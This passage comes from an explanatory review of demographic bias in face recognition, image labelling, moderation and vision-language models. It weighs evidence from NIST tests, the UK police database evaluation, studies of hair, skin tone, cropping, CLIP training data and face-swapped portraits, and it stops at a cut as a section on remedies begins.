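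For one-to-one matching, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 such comparisons overall give a false match, then compares the rates for each group. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups continued in the September 2026 results.

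### The UK police search system

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Officers typically start with a picture from a security camera, a phone or social media. The software returns a list of candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer compare with the original picture. Police treat the result as intelligence, not as evidence.

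In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec software used for these searches. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets and stated their own gender and ethnicity. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 for each combination of female or male and Asian, Black or White.

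The researchers searched for each volunteer with and without that person's reference photograph in the gallery. With the photograph present and no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table gives the share of searches without the photograph that produced at least one false match. Its last row gives the share of true matches that the software found.

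| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| True matches found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

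The widely reported rate of 9.9% for Black women applies only at a threshold of 0.80. It is based on 60 women, and the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 points implies a range of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for White women.

The Home Office summary does not give the threshold that police use, but it reports that the software finds over 99% of true matches at that setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. Searches of the real database may produce more false matches than the test did at the same threshold, because the database is about a hundred times as big as the one used in the test.

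The people at risk are those in the gallery, so the laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of the list by mistake, using a threshold of 0.70 and assuming that searches followed the ethnic and gender balance of arrests. Black women were 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the false top candidates. For Asian men the figures were 7% and 27%, and for White men 69% and 29%. White men were still the largest group of false top candidates because police search for them most often. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

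The test photographs were mostly clear, unlike many pictures from security cameras. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24 and that only about 2% gave a positive match. Some of the people it searched for were presumably not in the database, but Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* says the commissioner warned that many custody photographs are too poor for matching. The laboratory's figures may therefore be a poor guide to error rates in real investigations.

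### What the police and government did next

The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, DESIblitz reports, and ministers learned of it that October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called the delay disappointing given the ICO's regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

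Police chiefs raised the threshold and then reversed the decision. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have cut false matches from 2.7% of searches to 0.2%, while lowering the share of true matches found only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The loss could be much greater for blurred pictures, whose scores tend to be lower. The forces' complaint is therefore understandable, although some of the suspects they lost would have been false matches.

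The police defended the old setting by saying that trained staff check every candidate. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, criticised the use of the software without adequate safeguards. It knew of no one the bias had harmed, but said this was "more by luck than design", Quinn reports.

The Home Office was also using an old version of Cognitec's software. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a Cognitec manager says later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia, for its new national matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm too.

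In December 2025 the Home Office said that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026 it was making a stronger claim. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "highly accurate and without bias" and says that forces can introduce it from 2027. The first wording is easier to defend, because a test with a few dozen people per group can easily miss a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, even the old software had no statistically significant variation in false matches, although its rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women.

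The same announcement promises an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice and compulsory testing for bias by age, gender and race. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could seek a court order to stop it from using the technology.

The ICO, a regulator, audited five police forces' use of face matching and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live system, which scans passers-by, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

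The government also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias in the national database search had affected anyone. The inspectorate issued a warning about face matches in November 2026. *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports that officers do not always seem to have clear guidance on whether a match is enough to justify knocking on someone's door.

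### Hair and the gender gap

NIST's tests and the police test were not designed to find causes. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023) studied why matchers often make more errors of both kinds on women than on men. Earlier experiments had linked short hair to errors in gender classification. Hair has a different role in face matching, where it can hide part of the face and make two people look more or less alike.

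The researchers used MORPH, a large collection of portraits for research on ageing, and photographs taken at the University of Notre Dame. Software estimated how much of each picture showed hair. For White women in MORPH, hair most commonly filled between 40% and 50% of the picture, while for most men it filled less than 20%. Software also detected facial hair, which women almost never had, in 90% of the pictures of African-American men and 70% of those of White men.

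Two different men received lower similarity scores on average when only one had a beard than when both were bearded or both were clean-shaven. Scores were also lower when only one of the men was bald. Differences in hair and beards, rather than in facial structure, may therefore be part of the reason men have fewer false matches than women.

To make a fairer comparison, Bhatta and colleagues discarded pictures of people who were bald or had facial hair. They paired each remaining woman with the man whose hair covered the most similar part of the picture, and kept the pair only if the overlap was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the gap between women's and men's scores as d′, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The table shows this gap before and after matching for hair. The "balanced" matcher trained on equal numbers of women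 and men, with equal numbers of pictures of each.

| Photographs | Matcher | Pairs of different people | Pairs of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, African-American | ArcFace | 0.509 → 0.129 | 0.283 → 0.003 |
| MORPH, African-American | Balanced | 0.410 → 0.085 | 0.375 → 0.042 |
| MORPH, White | ArcFace | 0.246 → 0.185 | 0.208 → 0.004 |
| MORPH, White | Balanced | 0.287 → 0.113 | 0.260 → 0.028 |
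| Notre Dame, White | ArcFace | 0.224 → 0.061 | 0.228 → 0.000 |
| Notre Dame, White | Balanced | 0.204 → 0.023 | 0.261 → 0.091 |

In most rows the gap nearly disappeared. The largest change is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from the African-American pictures, the average gap between women and men for pairs of different people was 0.503, almost the same as in the full set. The figures for pairs of the same person are less reliable because some depend on very few pairs.

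The balanced matcher had about the same gender gap as ArcFace before the hair adjustment, so a shortage of women in the training pictures does not seem to be the main cause. The women in the balanced training set could still be too alike, for example in their hairstyles.

Matching for hair also changed who was in the comparison. Of 56,245 pictures of African-American men, only 2,127 remained. Men without beards and with as much hair as the women may be younger than average, and age affects false matches. In a check of 100 clean-shaven African-American men, the software for detecting facial hair correctly identified only 32 as clean-shaven, and the rest would have dropped out of the comparison. Editing the hair in a fixed set of photographs would keep the same people in the comparison, but image editing has its own problems.

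Whether this counts as shortcut learning depends on how hair affects the score. Hair that covers the cheeks and forehead removes information, and errors caused by that loss do not come from a shortcut. A matcher that uses a beard as part of a man's identity does rely on a shortcut, which works only while he keeps the beard. Bhatta and colleagues found lower scores for two pictures of the same man when he had a beard in only one, which is what such a shortcut would produce. Unusually, this shortcut would favour men in one respect, by lowering their rate of false matches.

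### Colour, brightness, training data and thresholds

A face matcher that used skin colour as a shortcut might give two strangers with similar skin too high a score. In *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* (complete colour blindness), Bhatta and colleagues tested whether matchers need colour. Matchers trained on colour pictures were about as accurate on greyscale versions of the test pictures as on the originals, and matchers trained only on greyscale pictures did about as well. The researchers think this is because the colour of one person's skin varies too much between photographs to be much use for recognition.

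This makes hue an unlikely cause of errors in these matchers. It does not rule out lightness, because a greyscale picture still shows whether skin is light or dark. The police test is some evidence against lightness as the main cause. At a threshold of 0.80, Black men had a false match rate of 0.4%, compared with 5.3% for Asian men and 9.9% for Black women. If dark skin were enough to cause false matches, Black men should have had a high rate too. Facial hair could explain the difference between Black men and women, but the laboratory did not record it, and among Asian people the rate was slightly higher for men.

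Poor lighting better explains false non-matches. NIST attributes many of them to problems with the photograph, such as underexposed dark skin, overexposed light skin, and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. In the police test at a threshold of 0.90, the software found 87% of true matches for Black people, 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people. Many of the volunteers' photographs were taken on phones in uncontrolled light, so exposure may have contributed to the lower figure for Black people.

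For false matches, however, NIST finds large gaps between groups even in photographs of excellent quality. It suggests that an algorithm may give all pairs of faces from one group higher similarity scores if that group was rare in its training pictures. A network trained on few East Asian faces may not have learned the features that distinguish them. In the 2019 evaluation, some algorithms developed in Asian countries lacked the large gap in false matches between Asian and White faces that was common in those developed elsewhere. This fits the training-data explanation well, but the algorithms also differed in other ways, and NIST did not study cause and effect.

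Such a shift in scores causes unequal error rates when all groups share one threshold. NIST notes that a system usually cannot change its threshold to suit the person in the picture. The police results can be used to estimate roughly how much separate thresholds would help. The table takes the false match rate for White women at a threshold of 0.80 as a baseline and shows which thresholds give other women a similar rate.

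| Group | Threshold | False matches | True matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 98.6% |
| Asian women | 0.85 | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Black women | 0.85 | 1.2% | 98.0% |
| Black women | 0.90 | 0.0% | 90.1% |

A threshold of 0.85 for Asian women would remove the gap in false matches, and the software would still find 98.8% of their true matches, compared with 99.2% at 0.80. For Asian men, a threshold of 0.90 gives results as good as those for White men at 0.80. For Black women, reducing false matches to 0.1% would take a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90, at which the software would find between 90.1% and 98.0% of true matches. The groups are small, but the software seems to be somewhat worse at telling Black women's faces apart, as well as giving them higher scores.

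The threshold also matters in software other than Cognitec's. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory told members of parliament in 2023 that a system used by London's Metropolitan Police became biased against Black people at low thresholds. He added that he did not believe the police used such settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

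The evidence for a shortcut is strongest for facial hair and the gender gap. Differences between regions and ethnic groups look more like the result of scarce training data, and they show up when the software applies the same match threshold to everyone. But nobody has tested this explanation by retraining the police software on different pictures. A network's failure to learn rare features may also not be the only reason that different people from the same group get high match scores.

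### Wrongful arrests and bans from shops

Police in the United States have arrested people because of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most of the known cases involve people who are not White. Higher false match rates for some groups could explain this, but so could police searching for people in those groups more often, or their photographs being more common in the gallery. The federation also describes a White grandmother in Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match.

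Before a face match leads to an arrest, someone has to choose a picture, accept the candidate and decide that no further checks are needed. One police force might therefore make an arrest after a match that another force would discard, even if the similarity scores were the same. To show that bias in the matcher caused a particular arrest, investigators would need the software's scores and threshold, and even those would not show whether the matcher had used a shortcut.

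The best-documented case of group harm is the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face matching to look for suspected shoplifters. NIST's slides cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff confronted customers, sometimes banned them, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission found more false matches in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. These findings establish the harm and its uneven distribution, but not how much the algorithm, poor pictures or the choice of neighbourhoods contributed.

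### Age estimation

Websites increasingly check visitors' ages with a model that estimates age from a single picture of the face. Because the estimates are inexact, a site for adults may set its pass mark well above 18. Bias in either direction is then a problem. Suppose the pass mark is 25 and the estimates for people of any given age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. If the estimates are right on average, 2.3% of 17-year-olds get in. If they are two years too high for one group, 6.7% of its 17-year-olds get in. If they are two years too low for another group, the site turns away 60% of its 26-year-olds instead of 40%.

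NIST also tests age estimators. In its 2024 evaluation of six algorithms, errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the rankings in NIST's recent results change with the demographic group, the weight given to different ages, image resolution and the pass mark. A site that picks the algorithm with the smallest average error may therefore get one that works poorly for teenage girls.

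Age-check models could plausibly use make-up and facial hair as shortcuts, since both are more common in adults than in children. A model that relied on them would overestimate the age of a girl wearing make-up and underestimate that of a clean-shaven man. Heatmaps from Sarridis and colleagues suggest that an age classifier can learn to rely on lipstick, but they do not show whether the products that websites use do so. Comparing a product's age estimates for the same people with and without make-up, or before and after shaving, would test this directly, because their true ages would stay the same.

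### The UK passport photo checker

The British government's online passport service uses a face-attribute model to check that an applicant's photograph meets the rules, for example that the eyes are open and the mouth is closed. In 2020 the BBC tested it with more than 1,000 photographs of politicians from around the world. The software rated the photograph as poor for 22% of darker-skinned women, 14% of lighter-skinned women, 15% of darker-skinned men and 9% of lighter-skinned men.

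Documents that *New Scientist* obtained in 2019 showed that the Home Office knew of a problem before it launched the service. Its research had found difficulties for people with very dark or very light skin, but officials judged the overall performance good enough. Difficulties at both ends of the range suggest that photographic exposure was a cause, but exposure does not explain why women did worse than men in the BBC's test. Some of the messages were also wrong about the face. For example, the service told a Black woman that her mouth looked open when it was closed. That mistake could come from training the model on too few faces like hers, or from a shortcut it had learned from the shape or colour of lips, but the BBC's test could not distinguish between these causes.

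## Image labelling, moderation and vision-language models

An image-labelling service describes a picture with a few words from a vocabulary of thousands, whereas face matchers and age estimators each answer one fixed question about a face. Most pictures have many correct labels, so a service can treat groups unequally through its mistakes or by choosing different correct labels for them. Online platforms use similar software in moderation to find pictures that contain weapons or nudity. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, can also produce judgements about people that no fixed list of labels covers.

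### The thermometer and the gun

Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes two tests of Google's image-labelling service by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. In one test, the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a hand-held thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. This evidence is anecdotal, because the two pictures showed different people and differed in more than skin colour.

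The other test was a controlled comparison, but it used only one picture, of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. The service again returned the label "gun". When AlgorithmWatch covered the hand with a salmon-coloured overlay, leaving the thermometer and background unchanged, the label changed to "monocular". But an overlay can also hide the skin's texture and change how sharply the hand stands out. Testing a dark overlay on a light-skinned hand, and a green one on both hands, would have helped to show whether skin tone was responsible.

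Within three days the service had stopped returning the label "gun". Tracy Frey, a director at Google, apologised and called the result "unacceptable", but said that the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tested several more pictures and thought that the service might simply be inaccurate. Google adjusted the confidence scores for firearms, which prevents some false firearm labels but leaves in place any link between dark skin and weapons that the model had learned.

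Kayser-Bril suspects that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training pictures, which would make this a case of shortcut learning. Outsiders cannot check, because Google has not published the pictures. In a later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that adding a dark overlay to a cartoon character's skin usually made Google's service label the character an animal. Too few training pictures of dark-skinned people could explain that error equally well. Google Photos labelled two Black people "gorillas" in 2015, and an article in the AI Incident Database quotes two former Google employees who blamed a shortage of Black people in the training pictures.

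### Face masks

In 2020, Ilinca Barsan, a data scientist at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson, ran 265 pictures of masked men and 265 of masked women through three labelling services. The table gives the results that Prothom Alo's *Google, IBM, Microsoft AI models fail to curb gender bias* lists for both genders.

| Service | Label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Duct tape | 28% | 15% |
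| Microsoft | Fashion accessory | 40% | 13% |
| IBM | Mask (correct) | 5% | 12% |

IBM's service also labelled 23% of the women as wearing a gag. Google's labelled 27% of the men as having facial hair.

With 265 pictures in each group, the difference in "duct tape" labels is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was not controlled, because the pictures showed different people in different places, wearing masks that ranged from home-made cotton to N95 respirators. If more women than men wore patterned cloth, "fashion accessory" would have been a more reasonable label for the women.

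Mask style is a poor explanation for another result. Microsoft's service gave the label "lipstick" to 14% of the masked women, although a mask normally covers the lips. It also mistook the mask for a beard in 12% of the pictures of men. The model probably inferred what should be on the lower half of the face from the upper half or the hair, as a model with a gender shortcut would. Barsan guessed that the duct tape results arose because the models had learned from web pictures of women as victims of violence, but this remains untested.

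### Portraits of members of Congress

*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) used official portraits of members of the US Congress to reduce the differences between pictures. Everyone in the portraits has the same job, wears business clothes and faces the camera, usually in front of a plain background. The women and men are still different people, so the comparison is matched but not fully controlled.

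Google's service gave the women an average of 5.3 labels about their bodies or physical traits and the men 1.8. It gave the women an average of 3 labels about occupations and the men 4.7. These averages control for age, party and race. "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men.

Many of the labels were correct. In a separate check on 9,250 pictures that the politicians had posted on Twitter, human reviewers usually agreed with the labels the service had chosen. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore used a measure that does not depend on mistakes:

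Pr(label | content, woman) = Pr(label | content, man)

If hair is equally visible on women and men, the image-labelling service should mention it equally often. Women in the portraits were about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, by the researchers' count. Yet the service applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men.

Other labels were wrong. Amazon's service labelled some of the women "teen" or "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's service applied the labels "kitchen" and "cake" to portraits that contained neither. These errors are better evidence of a shortcut than the extra mentions of hair, because when a portrait shows no kitchen, the only obvious basis for that label is the person pictured. A service could mention women's hair more often simply because the people who labelled its training pictures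 did so.

Google's service applied the label "smile" to over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men, whereas the researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. They advise against using this result because their own judgements of what counted as a smile were often inconsistent. Still, borderline cases would have to be extremely common among the men to explain the gap of more than 60 points between the researchers' count and Google's.

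The service also failed to detect some people. It found 75.5% of the women and 85.8% of the men in the portraits. In the Twitter pictures, it found 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men that human reviewers saw.

### Scores for suggestiveness

Moderation services from Google and Microsoft score pictures for "raciness", meaning how sexually suggestive they are. Two journalists tested these services and Amazon's on hundreds of photographs for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Microsoft's service scored a picture of two women in underwear at 96% and one of two men in underwear at 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence.

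These examples are anecdotal because the pictures differ in pose, clothing and much else, and the article gives no error rates for the whole collection. Microsoft said its initial investigation had not found a disproportionate rate of false alarms for women.

A more controlled test used one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, as the model. Mauro scored below 22% when bare-chested and in long trousers. His score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was held beside him. The person was the same each time, so the bra caused most of the change, not the apparent gender of the body. A bra is a cue correlated with gender, and is probably also more common in pictures that annotators had labelled suggestive. A test with one man and one garment cannot show how much of the difference between women and men in other pictures comes from clothing.

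The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got 8 views and the picture of the men got 655. The journalists suspected that LinkedIn had limited the post showing the women because of its score, but LinkedIn did not confirm this, and two posts are weak evidence. Platforms do not always suppress such pictures. In AlgorithmWatch's *Undress or fail*, posts containing women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear in volunteers' Instagram feeds, and those with bare-chested men were 28% more likely.

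### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter used to crop large pictures automatically for its previews. A model predicted how strongly each point in a picture would attract people's gaze (its saliency), and the tool cropped around the highest-scoring point. In 2020, users posted examples in which the tool kept a light-skinned person and cut out a dark-skinned one.

Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its tests so far had not shown racial or gender bias. It had made 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it could easily have missed a true preference of 55%.

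Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test for the company with 10,000 comparisons per pair of groups. They placed two celebrity photographs side by side and recorded which contained the highest-scoring point. The tool favoured women over men and, less strongly, White people over Black people. It chose White women over Black men 63.5% of the time. The stated margin of error of one percentage point covers only the random pairing of photographs. The smallest group had 213 photographs, so a different selection of celebrities might have changed the result by more than one point.

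The preference for White people depended on the surroundings. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, this preference shrank among women and reversed among men, but the preference for women over men remained. The researchers suggest that the model responded to contrast, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin would stand out more. In a Twitter user's earlier informal test with faces on a white background, the model had favoured Black people, which is consistent with this explanation.

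A larger test on white backgrounds would be useful, and Thong and colleagues came close to running one. They used 739 faces photographed under controlled conditions, mostly from the same collection as the informal test, and stacked them in pairs with white space in between. After 22,500 comparisons, they calculated a rating R for each face by the method that chess players use:

chance that the tool keeps face i rather than face j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

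The average ratings of lighter and darker faces differed by about 76 points, equivalent to a 60.7% preference for lighter skin. The tool also had a 58.3% preference for redder over yellower skin.

Contrast with the background therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation, from Yee and colleagues, is that dark eyes stand out more against light skin. This is consistent with a result from a small sample, in which the tool favoured Asian faces over both White and Black ones, since Asian faces often combine light skin with dark eyes. Both explanations are still guesses, but editing the eyes, skin and background separately in the same photographs would test them.

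Some users had also complained that the tool cropped pictures to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues tested 100 pictures of each gender, selected as likely to show whole bodies, and found at most three crops per gender that missed the head. Those crops centred on things like the numbers on sports shirts.

The tool always cropped around the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in scores could remove someone from the preview entirely, and everyone who posted the same picture would get the same crop. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias". They recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency, partly because no measure of equal treatment would give users control over how their pictures appeared.

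### How captions connect words with people

Many newer models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web instead of from a fixed list of labels. In CLIP, a widely used example, one network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. The captions don't mark which part of the picture a word describes, so the model can use anything that helps to find the right caption.

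Suppose that women appear in 90% of pictures captioned "nurse" and 30% of those captioned "surgeon". If the model has to choose between these captions for someone in hospital scrubs, and both are equally common, the gender of the person changes the odds considerably:

Woman: 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 to 1 in favour of "nurse"

Man: 0.70 / 0.10 = 7 to 1 in favour of "surgeon"

Even if the captions never mention gender, a model trained on them would learn to associate "nurse" with whatever distinguishes pictures of women, which may be faces, hair or clothes. Smaller collections contain similar gender cues, and models can amplify them.

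*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* measures these correlations in a dataset of 400 million captioned web pictures used to train several CLIP models. Software drew boxes around people and discarded boxes too small to judge, which left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures. To label gender, the researchers had three vision-language models label a sample of 3 million boxes. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 of these, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used it to label the rest. They labelled perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way.

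Automatic labels could contain the same shortcuts that the audit is looking for, so two people checked 648 of the boxes. The classifier never confused women with men, although it sometimes relied on clothing to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden. Race labels were less certain. The classifier's agreement with the reviewers was 0.64, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

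Men filled about 42% of the boxes and women 35%. White people were about four times as common as Black people, the next largest group, though race was unclear in more than half of the boxes. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high, and the share of White people was 22% lower. A caption might describe a victim, a police officer or an actor, but a model that only matches words with pictures may still learn to associate these groups with crime.

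### From the captions to the models

To find out whether models reproduce such correlations, the researchers compared the data with CLIP's behaviour, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they took the captioned pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share showing women. They measured CLIP's own leaning as

leaning = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / spread of the similarities

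The share of women in the training pictures accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender leanings from word to word, depending on the test pictures. In a similar test of two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each word and counted the women. The share of women in the training pictures accounted for 63% or 64% of the variation.

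These percentages measure how well a straight line predicts which words lean towards women or men, and by how much relative to one another. They are not the share of gender bias that comes from the data. If a model doubled the leaning that every word has in the data, the figure would be 100%, even though half of the model's bias would come from amplification. The remaining 30–40% does not necessarily come from the models either, because a word can acquire a leaning indirectly, by appearing in captions alongside another word that has one. Using curves instead of straight lines improved the prediction by only one to three points.

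The researchers did not retrain CLIP on altered captions, so the finding is only a correlation. It is still strong evidence that the biases come largely from the data, because these CLIP models learned from these captions. The evidence is less direct for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of a larger, related collection. Results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who were not White appeared with each word.

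A CLIP model could associate "nurse" more closely with women on average and still recognise every male nurse in a clear photograph, so the strength of that association does not measure how often the model makes mistakes.

### Changing only the face

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* tests how models respond when only the face in a picture changes. The researchers started with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations, including doctor, cook and chief executive. An image editor changed the face in each one to match ten combinations of race and gender, while keeping the clothes, pose and background. The resulting 480 pictures form a set called FOCUS. In the accompanying tests, called REFLECT, models compare two versions of a picture, judge one version, or recommend a salary.

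In the comparisons, a model had to choose which of two people seemed to have a higher income, to be better educated, or to be more comfortable to approach for directions. The researchers asked each question twice, with the pictures in opposite order, and kept only consistent answers. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the more favoured group when comparing people from two groups. These percentages are calculated from the paper's measure of distance from 50%.

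| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

A model that chose at random would score roughly 56–58%, because each question paired any two groups at most 48 times and the model would usually choose one group slightly more often by chance. The income results are far above that. Models generally chose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach, and seldom chose Black women as higher earners.

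However, the researchers instructed the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that has learned a stereotype but would never act on it could get the same scores as one that would. The researchers report that other wordings gave stable results, but forcing a choice still exaggerates small leanings, because a model that rates one person 1% more likely to earn more has to give the same one-letter answer as a model that rates it a certainty. Almost a fifth of the comparisons dropped out, mostly because a model refused to answer.

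The second task showed one portrait and asked for a salary bracket or level of education. Models gave men higher salaries but differed on which gender they rated as better educated. In a check of the salary answers, the average for men was 12.9% higher than for women. The gap was still 11.2% when the check included only pictures in which the edited face matched the gender of the original body, so mismatched faces and bodies were not the main cause.

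Gemini's results on this task also give some idea of how much clothes and backgrounds matter. The researchers compared them with its results on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which both vary. They measured how far the salary answers for each group differed from those for everyone, with 0 meaning no difference. The figure was 7.5 with ordinary photographs and 4.2 with edited faces for women, 11.7 and 4.7 for men, and 19.4 and 3.9 for Black people. Much of the gap in uncontrolled tests may therefore come from correlated cues outside the face. But the two sets differ in other ways too, and for education the edited faces sometimes produced the larger differences.

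The salary recommendations are closest to a real decision. A model received a job title, a short biography and a portrait, and recommended a salary. The researchers paired every portrait with 50 biographies for the same occupation, making 24,000 cases. Changing only the face could change the recommendation, but the size and direction of the effect varied with the model and the job. The effect was largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not White. Gender usually made less difference. A few very high salaries could distort the averages, and the researchers warn that opposite effects in different jobs can cancel out in a pooled statistical test.

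Editing the faces may have changed other features too. By one check, 12.1% of the pictures had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph, though excluding them hardly affected which groups seemed comfortable to approach. The researchers also acknowledge that the edits may alter apparent age or the area around the collar. Individual answers were not very stable. Flipping the pictures left to right changed about 18% of the salary brackets but did not significantly change the differences between groups. The study used only eight source photographs per occupation, so its figures do not estimate how models treat people in general. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

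### When there is no right answer

A thermometer should not be labelled a gun, whatever the skin colour of the person holding it. If changing the colour of the hand turns correct labels into wrong ones in many pictures, the model is using a feature irrelevant to the task. A test of salary guesses has no correct answers to compare against, because a stranger's salary can't be determined from a picture.

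Suppose male lawyers in some country earn an average of $110,000 and female lawyers $90,000. A model that estimates a lawyer's income from a portrait alone will make smaller errors, on average, if it predicts $110,000 for men and $90,000 for women than if it predicts $100,000 for everyone. These predictions are stereotypes but not shortcuts, because the correlation between gender and income still holds for the people the model is applied to, just as melanoma really was more common on light skin at the clinic.

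Recommending a salary is a different task, because the biography is supposed to determine the answer. Two candidates with the same biography should get the same offer, so edited pictures can reveal unequal treatment even when nobody knows the right salary. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on what the model's developers wanted it to learn. A gender gap might be accurate if they wanted it to predict what employers pay, but if they wanted it to estimate what the work is worth, gender is a shortcut that happened to fit the salaries in the training data.

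Suggestiveness is harder still, because people's opinions are the only standard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Guardian that the annotators may have been men who associated a man exercising with fitness but considered a woman exercising racy. If a classifier reproduced their ratings, the fault would be in the labels. It would be using a shortcut only if it also gave high scores to pictures that those annotators considered harmless, such as a man standing next to a bra. Having the annotators rate the same pictures would distinguish biased labels from a shortcut.

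## Trials of remedies

If a shortcut causes a gap between groups, stopping a model from using the shortcut should narrow the gap. A trial of a remedy therefore also tests whether the shortcut is the cause, but only if the remedy changes nothing else, and most remedies do. For instance, giving a rare group more weight in training can weaken a shortcut, but it can also compensate for a shortage of examples and move the decision threshold.

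### Training for the worst group

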